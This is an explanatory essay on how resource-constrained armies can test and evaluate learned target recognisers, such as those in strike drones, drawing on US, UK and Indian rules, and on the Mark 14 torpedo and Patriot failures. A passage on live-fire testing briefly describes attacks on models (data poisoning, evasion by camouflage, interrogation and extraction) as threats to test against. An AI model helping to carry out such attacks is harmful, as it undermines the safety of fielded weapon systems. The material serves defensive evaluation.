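# How resource-constrained militaries can test and evaluate learning systems before fielding them

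## What does testing a learning system involve, and what makes a military short of the means to do it?

Test and evaluation finds out how military equipment behaves and judges whether that behaviour is good enough. Testing produces the evidence, as when a crew fires a missile at a towed target and records where it goes. Evaluation compares that record with stated criteria. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates both from the decision to field a system, which is usually made by someone outside the test organisation who also weighs operational need, cost and schedule. If the enemy is at the border, a general may field a weapon that tested badly, but the tester's job is to make sure the general knows about the results.

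Armed forces divide testing into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing the system, to find faults and check that it meets its specifications. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of ordinary soldiers, under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, to see whether it does its job. A radio can pass every laboratory test and still fail operational testing because a cold, tired signaller wearing gloves cannot work the buttons.

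In both stages, engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that the system matches its specification, and validation means checking that it is fit for its intended use. A system can pass verification and fail validation because the specification may be wrong. For example, it may call for a camera that recognises vehicles in the open at two kilometres when the enemy parks under trees. Machine-learning developers use "validation data" more narrowly, for the examples on which they check and tune a model during training. A supplier who reports good validation results may therefore mean only that the model did well on those examples.

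A learning system is one whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data, not only from hand-written rules. In a hypothetical example of the testing problem, a small army is buying 300 strike drones for €12 million, or €40,000 each. Each drone has a camera and a learned target recogniser, which is software that picks out enemy vehicles in the camera's images. The army can make 40 live test flights before it decides whether to field the drones.

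### How a target recogniser learns

The developers collect a large set of images, and people label each one as a tank, lorry, tractor or empty field. The recogniser is typically a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns the brightness values of an image into a score for each label. The chain contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of them, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The scores are meaningless at first, so a training program runs a batch of images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling.

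In symbols, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make this average small:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ training images, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output and $L$ is a penalty for being wrong. The sum includes only the training images, so it does not penalise errors on images unlike them. Because the formula averages the penalties, a network can score well overall while failing badly on a rare kind of image.

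Developers hold back some of their images, commonly 10 to 30 per cent, to check the finished model. A buyer should want a stricter check, using an independent test dataset that the developer never receives and so cannot use in training or tuning. Without one, the buyer cannot easily tell whether a model has learned what a tank looks like or has learned quirks of the supplier's photographs.

Reading the recogniser's code does not show whether it can tell tanks from tractors. If a programmer of conventional software wrote the rule "treat any hot object between six and eight metres long as a tank", an inspector could see that a seven-metre tractor with a warm engine would qualify. The recogniser's code has no such rule. It consists of instructions for multiplying and adding, which could be the same in a network that failed at the task. The difference lies in the parameters, which generally have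 no straightforward meaning in terms of the task. If the developers photographed most of their tanks on bare earth, the network's scores may depend partly on bare earth, but no label in the file will show this.

Partial remedies include tools that highlight which parts of an image most influenced an output, and mathematical methods that can in some cases bound a model's worst error. The Department of Defense presents these as supplements to testing. A record of how a model was trained is also not enough to establish what it will do. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the department's rules for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, warns that repeated training runs on the same data can yield different models. Test results therefore apply only to the particular set of parameters tested.

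So testers have to run the system and watch what it does, and with many learned models they cannot assume that it will work in conditions between those they tested. A gun that shoots accurately at 10 and at 20 kilometres will very probably shoot accurately at 15, because its behaviour changes smoothly with range, and engineers know the exceptions, such as speeds close to that of sound. With many learned models, a tiny change in the input can produce a sharply different output. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the conditions under which a model fails may be scattered among those under which it works, with no theory to predict where. Testers may not even be able to repeat a failure, since they cannot put exactly the same image in front of the camera twice. The guidebook advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately, probably by different methods. This is difficult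 for an army with 40 flights, because it amounts to two test programmes.

### What can change after approval

A tester also needs to know what will stay fixed once the army has approved the system. The simplest arrangement is a frozen model, whose parameters change only when a new version is approved. If all 300 drones carry the same frozen recogniser, testing it on one drone provides evidence about the other 299, although cameras and motors still vary between drones.

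A supplier may instead retrain the model with new images from the front and issue a new version every few weeks or months. Each version stays fixed while it is in service, but its parameters differ from those of the last version, so it may fail where the old one worked. The army at least knows the date of the change and can hold the new version back until someone has checked it.

A model that trains in the field has no such date. Its parameters change during use in response to sensor data, so drones that start with identical models can end up with different ones after flying over different ground. In principle, the army could have 300 different recognisers within a month, none of them tested in its current state.

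Another kind of learning system is the agent built on a language model, a program that pursues a goal over many steps, calls on other software, and keeps a memory between sessions. Even if the model's parameters never change, the agent's memory does, and this alters what the agent does next. Richard and colleagues point out that such an agent is not the same test article from one week to the next, even when nobody has declared a change. Militaries are already buying agents for headquarters work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon's 2024 manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

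Training in the field and retained memory are both forms of in-service learning, meaning that they change a system's behaviour during use. A small army should find out which one its supplier plans to use before signing a contract, because each has a different retesting cost.

### Envelopes, shifts and assurance cases

No test budget covers every situation, so the army has to define an operating envelope, which is the range of places, weather, targets, enemy action and tasks for which it approves the system. Limits on altitude, speed and weather describe much of the envelope for an aircraft. For the drone, the army might write "listed types of vehicle, temperate farmland, daylight, no fog, light jamming", and it should have evidence for each phrase. Even a coarse grid of five vehicle types, three seasons, three kinds of weather, day or night, and jamming on or off has 180 combinations (5 ×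 3 × 3 × 2 × 2). Forty flights could test fewer than a quarter of them, even with only one flight for each.

A model can also fail inside its approved envelope when the images it receives in use differ from those it was trained and tested on, a difference called distribution shift. A first snowfall can cause it, and so can an enemy who starts welding cages onto vehicles. Frozen models are as exposed as any other kind, because their parameters stay fixed while conditions change. Distribution shift is a reason to be wary of general maturity labels. Engineers often grade technology on a nine-level readiness scale, and *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) points out that an AI model might reach level seven, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution.

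The army needs an assurance case to draw a conclusion about 300 drones at war from 40 test flights. An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. The claim might be that the recogniser almost never marks a civilian vehicle as a target over farmland in daylight. The evidence would be the flights and the results on images that the supplier never had. The argument has to show, among other things, that the test range looks enough like the likely battlefield, that the delivered drones use the same version of the recogniser that was tested, and that the vehicles in the trial were hidden as an enemy would hide them.

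Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak point. They write that claims and evidence without a sound argument create the appearance of assurance but leave the inference unexamined. They reached this view by extracting 240 test practices from public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and asking what each practice assumes about the system under test. They acknowledge that much of the strain they describe is inferred, not shown by experiment, and they study language-model agents, not image recognisers. Still, the small army's argument has the same weakness if it flies all its trials on one range in one season.

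### The kinds of scarcity

A military can lack several things it needs for testing, and more money would fix only some of these shortages. Learned systems need broader evaluation, which the Department of Defense expects to cost more and take longer. A military may also have too few systems to use up in tests. If all 40 flights ended in a real strike, the army would use up €1.6 million worth of drones, more than an eighth of the purchase price, before it had paid for a range, targets or staff. It could recover the drones instead, but then it would learn nothing about the last seconds of an attack.

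A military may also lack a suitable test range. A realistic trial needs empty land and airspace and permission to jam radio signals, and a small or crowded country may have no site that offers all three. Even Britain finds some conditions hard to reproduce on its ranges. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance paper *Test and Evaluation (T&E): Future Advantage Through Evaluation*, updated in January 2026, lists the contested electromagnetic conditions of modern war among them. It adds that satellite surveillance now persistently undermines the secrecy of outdoor trials.

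Realistic enemy equipment is even scarcer. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that testers cannot usefully represent an adversary's advanced systems in live trials or in isolated virtual ones. The small army may have to test the recogniser on its own lorries, covered in netting, without knowing whether the scores will carry over to the vehicles it will face.

Testing also requires people who can plan the trials, assemble the test images, understand the model and do the statistics. The British ministry reports high demand for some niche skills, and it can recruit from a much larger pool than a small army can.

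Buyers can easily overlook data rights, the contractual permission to obtain and use the supplier's training data, the trained model and the documents that describe them. The American manual makes the programme manager responsible for getting this material to the testers. Without it, the small army cannot check whether the training images included snow, or whether the test images it believes are new were also in the training set. A buyer who discovers after signing that the contract lacks these rights has little leverage to obtain them.

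Finally, a military may lack the time to test. Trial seasons end, enemies adapt, and software changes faster than test schedules allow for. The UK Ministry of Defence expects that some software-defined or highly automated systems may need updates within minutes or hours.

One resource can replace another only up to a point. Extra money can buy more drones for testing, but it cannot provide snow for a test in July, and a good statistician can do little about training data that the supplier refuses to show.

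### Large militaries run short too

The clearest recent example is a staff shortage in the United States. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 as an independent check on how the armed services test their weapons. The services run the trials and write the initial evaluations. The office reviews their test plans and writes a separate assessment, which may differ from theirs. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave the office with 30 civilian and 15 military staff and no contractor support.

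*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) audit for Congress, reports that authorised civilian posts at the Pentagon's testing office fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June 2025, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), an article on the same audit, gives a different starting figure of 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. GAO found that the group responsible for land warfare went from 19 posts to 4 and had recovered only to 5. The number of programmes the testing office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though not all of that drop was a loss of scrutiny, because some programmes had ended or merged with others.

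In the memorandum that ordered the cut, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had identified "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. He said the changes would save more than $300 million a year. A former senior defence official, quoted anonymously in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, thought the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe because the services have robust testing of their own. The official would have been more worried by a change in testing standards.

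The critics' case rests largely on what the remaining staff told the auditors. Staff said they had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields where they lacked expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO also found that the stop on contractor support disrupted access to test data for about two months. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that the office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 projects on the Pentagon's fast-track acquisition route in February 2026. In a letter published that August (Senator Warren's office, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the Pentagon had supplied no justification for the cuts as of May, and asked for the analysis behind the $300 million.

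The evidence of harm is indirect so far and comes mainly from the people who inherited the extra work. GAO also credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes. But undocumented shortfalls do not appear in statistics, so the absence of known failures after a year proves little. The former official's reassurance also depends on a second layer of testers in the services. A small army has no such layer, so its one test team has to provide the second opinion as well as the first.

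The dispute has since spread to public access. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has put copies online, argues that the removal appears to break federal law. Foreign armies that buy American weapons could also read those reports for free.

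Britain has long-established test ranges and a long-term agreement with the company QinetiQ for range services, but it is limited in how realistic it can make its trials. The UK Ministry of Defence writes that it is "not practical or affordable" to conduct operationally realistic live testing of increasingly capable, highly integrated and adaptive systems within the United Kingdom. The ministry gives no costings and makes this claim in a paper that argues for more investment in digital methods, so the claim is better read as a considered policy judgement than as a measurement. The ministry proposes combining simulation, range trials and data from equipment on exercises and operations, and working with allies who face the same risks.

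## What do existing rules require before a learning system is fielded?

A small army can copy another country's test rules for free, and the United States publishes unusually detailed ones. Manual 5000.101, in force since 9 December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does.

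The Department of Defense wrote these procedures mainly for supervised learning, the training on labelled examples that produced the small army's target recogniser. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward when they turn out well. A supplier might use reinforcement learning to teach a drone to fly under jamming, in which case the manual would cover the drone's target recogniser but not the component that flies it.

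The department promised to extend the manual to these techniques but does not seem to have done so yet. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's procurement staff, has entries up to April 2026 and still dates the manual's parent instruction to 9 December 2024. This is only indirect evidence, because the department could revise the manual without changing the parent instruction.

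### Four sets of data

Under the manual, a programme needs four datasets. Developers fit the model to the training dataset, and nobody may use those images to judge operational performance. Developers tune the model's settings on the validation dataset, which comes from the same population of images. When learning is complete, developers and testers both run the model on a shared test dataset so that they are measuring the same thing. Only the testers have access to the independent test dataset, which must not share any examples with the other three.

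The shared test dataset lets a buyer check a supplier's claim. If the supplier reports 95 per cent accuracy and the buyer gets 80 per cent on the same images, something is wrong with the software, the delivered file or the claim. But a supplier who holds the images can tune the recogniser to them, so the testers also need the withheld set.

The department wants the independent dataset to represent real operations and to allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It should include examples that resemble the training data and examples that do not, and grow over time. For the drone, that could mean clear summer pictures of tanks, pictures taken in snow or through a muddy lens, and pictures of burnt-out hulls and a tractor towing a long pipe. Testers may use synthetic images as well as real ones.

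Under the ban on shared examples, a supplier could still train on one video frame and the army could test on another taken a fraction of a second later, even though the two are nearly the same picture. It would be safer to reserve all the data from some days, places and vehicles for testing. The department does give testers a way to notice the problem. Its examples of how to judge whether a test is adequate include how similar the test data is to the training data and how closely it matches the environment where the system will operate.

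The programme manager also has to set up a "trusted agent" with the test organisations to help build and maintain the test datasets. In a small army, the agent could be one officer with a camera team and a locked hard drive, as long as the officer does not work for whoever wants the purchase to go through.

### The model alone, then the whole drone

Testing starts with the model as a standalone component. The department lists items that this testing "may include", but it uses "must include" for testing the model inside the complete system.

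Standalone testing is the cheap part, because an engineer can run thousands of images through the recogniser overnight without using up a drone. The engineer can record its errors, its biases and how much its behaviour varies between training runs. The methods the department names include fuzz testing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, and differential testing, in which testers compare the outputs of similar programs and investigate the disagreements. An army with two bidders for its contract could do differential testing at almost no cost by running both recognisers on the same images and looking first at those on which they differ.

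These results may not carry over to the aircraft if the army tested the full-size model on a workstation, because the supplier may compress the model to fit the drone's small processor. The department therefore tells testers to consider how compression or conversion affects the model.

Testers also have to assess how often the system does its task, how often it does something unintended, how fast it responds and whether people can use it. They ask whether a user can predict and interpret its actions, including outside the conditions in which it works well, and whether the user notices unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. For the drone, testers might ask whether a soldier on a third consecutive night shift notices that the recogniser has marked a tractor by mistake. The army could test part of this on the ground by showing operators recorded flights that include the recogniser's mistakes.

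The department also wants quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which require specialists and laboratory equipment that a small army is unlikely to have. Testers must also evaluate the consequences of errors, which a small army can do without a laboratory. Missing a tank wastes a €40,000 drone, while mistaking a tractor for one may kill the driver, so a single error rate that combines the two hides how often each occurs.

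### Attacks, monitoring and retesting

Live-fire testers have to include attacks on the model itself. In data poisoning, an enemy slips doctored examples into the training data, such as photographs of tanks labelled as lorries. Evasion happens on the battlefield, when a crew paints or covers a vehicle so that the recogniser misses it. Interrogation means feeding a system repeated inputs to learn how it responds, which an enemy could do with a captured drone. The manual's glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data, though security engineers often use the word more narrowly, for stealing a working copy of a model.

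A small army can test for evasion with its own soldiers, a lorry and some netting. Checking for poisoning is much harder, and nearly impossible without the supplier's training data.

The department's requirements continue after fielding. Every test strategy needs a monitoring plan to catch changes in the design or the environment that may call for more testing. Testers must make it possible to promptly detect data drift, a gradual shift in the data's distribution. They must also support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version if the current one does not work as intended.

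The programme manager, not the department, has to set the criteria that will trigger a new operational test. For the drone, these might be a new version of the recogniser, a different camera, the first winter and a new kind of enemy camouflage. The army could write that list quickly, but acting on it is harder, because each trigger may require more flights and the army has already used the 40 it had. Test plans must also state when and how often the model will be trained, including during the test. Otherwise the army might average the results of several different recognisers and report them as one.

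The department ties the scope of testing to a risk assessment, which helps buyers with little money. A small programme can justify light testing of software that predicts battery life and put most of its effort into target recognition. Scaling down in this way follows the manual's logic only if the programme has done the assessment.

### When an autonomous weapon needs permission

A separate American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs whether anyone may develop or field an autonomous weapon. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

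Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The small army's drone could be either. If an operator selects one lorry on the screen and the drone homes in on it after the radio link fails, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the army sends the same drone to search a valley for any tank, the drone is autonomous, because neither a general class of target nor a particular model of tank counts as a specific group under the directive.

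Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks, and the formation scatters before the drones arrive. The directive is unclear about whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships under an operator's supervision. The officials check, among other things, that:

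- the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks an operator;
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- lawyers have reviewed it, and someone will monitor changes in its inputs, environment and use.

A weapon that does not need this review must still be tested. The department requires realistic developmental and operational tests of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whatever purchasing route a programme takes. Changes made after the initial operational test need enough testing to show that critical safety features have not degraded. A substantial change in the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures can require a new senior review of an autonomous weapon.

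Outsiders know little about how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it, more than six years after the directive's first version. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that Congress has since legislated on the notification of such waivers.

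On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A foreign army that copies the 2023 rules should therefore check for newer ones. Five days after the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft bill that would write the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would add criteria for testing and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's testing office, which has shrunk and whose budget the administration had proposed cutting by two-thirds.

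Two American guidebooks from 2025 offer advice on developmental testing, mainly that it should start earlier. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends using early results to shape both the design and the plan for how troops will use the system, so as to avoid costly rework. It gives particular attention to emergent behaviour, teamwork between people and machines, and calibrated trust, which means that users rely on a system about as much as its performance deserves. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) addresses what changes when designers remove the human operator or greatly reduce the operator's part. A small army buying a finished drone is too late to apply much of this advice, but it can still ask for a prototype during the competition and have a few of its own operators try it.

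### Britain, India and the law of war

Britain's nearest counterpart is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It turns five ethical principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability) into duties for the ministry's staff. The ministry's organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI and assess the ethical risks of their projects. The rules mainly concern who answers for a system and how far up the hierarchy a risky decision must go. A small army can copy these arrangements with a one-page list of appointments, but it would still need the American manual for guidance on assembling a test dataset.

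India's armed forces launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework in October 2024. Its principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. These are broad enough to apply to a personnel database as well as a weapon. An evaluator testing a strike drone would have to give robustness far more weight than privacy, and decide what evidence of robustness to accept.

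Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies whatever the state's budget. Because it covers acquisition, a state that buys a drone abroad must make the determination itself rather than leave it to the supplier's government. Britain has joined the treaty, but the United States and India have not. The Pentagon nonetheless requires legal reviews of both new and modified weapons under its Directive 3000.09.

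The treaty does not prescribe any test, but lawyers cannot do the review without test evidence. The Protocol forbids attacks with weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Whether the small army can direct its drone this way depends partly on how often the recogniser confuses tractors with tanks over the ground where the army plans to use it. If the army tests this poorly, its legal review will be poor too. No international body inspects these reviews, so a government could approve the drone based only on the seller's claims, and other countries might never know.

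### Rules without pass marks

None of these texts sets a numerical score that a target recogniser must reach. Manual 5000.101 is the most concrete. It requires each test strategy to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, but leaves the passing score to the programme's own requirements. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not specify those thresholds. Just Security notes that "appropriate levels" has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. The British and Indian frameworks state principles, and Article 36 deals with a legal question.

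The vagueness is frustrating for a buyer, but a universal pass mark would be worse than it sounds. The manual's three metrics have simple definitions:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{\text{all images}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of tanks that the recogniser marks as tanks, $FP$ the number of other images it marks as tanks, $FN$ the number of tanks it misses, and $TN$ the number of other images it leaves unmarked. Suppose the army tests the recogniser on 1,000 images, 100 of which show a tank. The recogniser marks 120 images as tanks, 90 of them correctly. Its recall is 90 per cent, its precision is 75 per cent and its accuracy is 96 per cent.

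If only 100 of 10,000 images show tanks, and the recogniser makes mistakes at the same rates as before, it finds 90 of the tanks but also marks 330 images that show no tank. Accuracy rises slightly, to 96.6 per cent, but precision falls to 21 per cent, so nearly four out of five of the images it marks as tanks show something else. The recogniser would meet a 95 per cent accuracy requirement in both cases.

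The small army therefore has to write its own thresholds for a stated mix of vehicles and surroundings, with a separate limit on how often the drone mistakes civilian vehicles for targets. It should do so before the trials, because afterwards it will be tempted to set them to match the drone's results.

### The pressure for speed

While these rules require more evidence, governments have been trying to buy faster. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy set a target of deploying new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of their public release. In the June memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In November the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued guidance meant to reform the Pentagon's slow approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected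 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review set out a procurement route that would award contracts for commercial technology, such as drones and software, within three months.

The Pentagon's 30-day target, its shortest deadline, applies to frontier models. These are mostly generative AI, which the Pentagon's operational test manual does not cover. The White House has ordered standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October 2026, and plans for a national security AI test range if Congress funds it. But officials are to submit the methods at "appropriate classification levels" and publish them only where appropriate, so foreign armies may never see all of them.

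Britain's three-month deadline is for signing a contract, which leaves room to test afterwards. But the small army risks signing first and then discovering that it has no right to reject what it tests. Even on a generous reading, the deadline lets it test in only one season's weather.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, argues for haste. It says that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. It estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. An army that waits for perfect evidence keeps fighting with older weapons, which may miss more often or put more of its own soldiers in danger. Combat also provides evidence that a test range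 cannot, because the enemy is real and is trying to win.

The argument is weaker for full autonomy than for modest functions. In the same paper, Bondar and Mande write that no one has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that plans, finds and strikes by itself, though they think Russia has come closest. They describe target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine, and those are closer to what the small army is buying. They want the force to experiment in training and exercises and to analyse each mission afterwards to learn where the system fails, so they are not asking for less evaluation. An army that fields the drones quickly but keeps no records would take the risks of their approach and lose most of its benefit.

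In a letter on the planned rewrite of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks, beginning with friendly fire. He also warned that an incident could make the United States lose access to foreign bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. The warning applies even more to a small army that depends on its neighbours' roads and airfields.

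The 2023 text of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and it sets out how to win approval for weapons that choose and attack targets with no further human input. It therefore does not support a Pentagon official's claim, reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

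A rushed schedule most harms the duties that require testing across seasons, access to test ranges and repeated trials. It has little effect on collecting test images or drafting contract clauses, because an army can do both before it chooses a supplier. The table sorts the main duties in the Department of Defense's manual and directive, along with the Article 36 review, by what they would require of the small army. The cost ratings are estimates for the 300-drone purchase, not official figures.

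| Duty | What the small army would need | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold an independent test dataset | Cameras, its own vehicles, people to label images, one trusted officer | Low |
| Obtain model and data cards, which document a model's limits and its data | A contract clause; the supplier writes them | Low |
| Secure access to training data, parameters and settings | A lawyer and an engineer before signature | Low before signing, high afterwards |
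| Write down thresholds and retest triggers | A few days of staff time | Low to write, high to act on |
| Test the model alone | A computer, the withheld images, one capable engineer | Low to moderate |
| Review the weapon's legality | A lawyer who can question the testers | Low to moderate, if test results exist |
| Check whether operators notice errors | Recorded flights, ordinary soldiers, some live flights | Moderate |
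| Try to fool the recogniser with camouflage and decoys | Soldiers, netting, vehicles, some live flights | Moderate |
| Test for poisoning, interrogation and extraction | AI security specialists and the supplier's data | High |
| Measure operators' mental and physical strain | Human-factors specialists and equipment | High |
| Run realistic trials against an adapting enemy | A range, jamming, enemy-like vehicles, many drones | High |
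| Build and check simulations that support the live trials | Software, range measurements, a standing team | High |
| Monitor the fielded drones and retest after changes | Data from the front, analysts, a yearly trial budget | High |

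## What happened when weapons went to war with too little testing?

Live trials against realistic targets are the tests a poor army is most tempted to skip, because each one can use up a weapon. The US Navy skipped them for that reason before the Second World War, and its submarine crews then spent almost two years discovering faults that the trials would have revealed.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the war with the Mark 14 torpedo. The crew set the torpedo's running depth, and its Mark 6 exploder could set off the charge in two ways. A magnetic device reacted to the steel of a ship overhead, so that the torpedo would explode under the keel, away from the armour on the ship's sides. A contact device reacted to a direct hit.

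Each torpedo cost about $10,000, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, an account by a former commander of the US submarine force. The navy could not afford to lose any, so it filled the warhead with water for practice shots. At the end of its run, the torpedo expelled the water and floated up, and it then went back into storage. Crews set these shots to run deep enough to pass under the target ship without damaging it. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, an official navy history (Cox, 2017), adds that an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor. The practice torpedoes passed under the ships, and the navy counted the tests as successes. It never fired a production torpedo at an actual target before the war, whereas Japan carried out extensive live firings against ships.

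The navy had therefore tested neither the exploder nor the warhead, and it had not checked closely how deep the torpedo ran with a real charge on board. All three of the main faults lay there. They were hard to find because a shot had to get past one fault before it could reveal the next:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{right depth})\times P(\text{no early explosion})\times P(\text{contact device fires})$$

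Each probability applies only to the torpedoes that passed the previous step. If nine in ten torpedoes run too deep to touch the hull, 100 shots test the contact device at most ten times.

The first fault was that torpedoes with live warheads ran about ten feet deeper than set, so they passed under their targets without exploding. To the captain, this looked like a miss. On 24 December 1941 the captain of USS *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and hit nothing. The Bureau of Ordnance, the office responsible for the navy's weapons, blamed the captains.

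In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines in the south-west Pacific, had a submarine fire at a net off Albany, Australia. A torpedo set to run at ten feet cut a hole 25 feet down. The bureau objected that the practice warhead had upset the torpedo's balance, so Lockwood had the warhead modified, repeated the trial and found the same fault. By then Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, a year's production, with very little success.

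Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, many exploded too early. Waves near the surface disturbed the magnetic device, and a torpedo on a shallow setting could enter the ship's magnetic field and explode about 50 feet short of the hull, which looked through a periscope like a perfect hit. In April 1943 one captain fired all ten of his tubes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Cox writes that seven of those torpedoes would have hit if they had not exploded prematurely. The Pacific Fleet switched off its magnetic devices that June, though a neighbouring command kept them on until March 1944.

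That left the contact device, and crews began to hear torpedoes hit hulls without exploding. Lockwood had two torpedoes fired at a Hawaiian cliff, and one was a dud that his men could recover and take apart. His staff then filled warheads with concrete, fitted them with real exploders and dropped them 90 feet onto a steel plate. Seven of the first ten failed. When the staff tilted the plate so that the warheads hit at an angle, the exploders worked every time. A square hit stopped the torpedo so abruptly that friction held back the firing pin. The best shots were therefore the most likely to fail. A lighter pin solved the problem, and the first submarine to carry it on patrol left Pearl Harbor on 30 September 1943.

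Ten live shots before the war would have used $100,000 worth of torpedoes and an old ship as a target. At the same price of $10,000 each, the 800 torpedoes fired by mid-1942 cost about $8 million, although some of them sank ships. The drop test was even cheaper because it didn't need complete torpedoes. Ten drops were enough only because the fault was so common, and testers could easily miss a rare fault in ten trials.

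If the small army recovered its drones after every trial flight, it would repeat the navy's mistake of never testing whether the warheads go off.

### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery protecting the air base there did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the battery's clock.

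Engineers designed Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, crews left it in fixed positions and ran it day and night against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. The army had not expected such long runs. GAO records an endurance test after the attack but mentions none before it.

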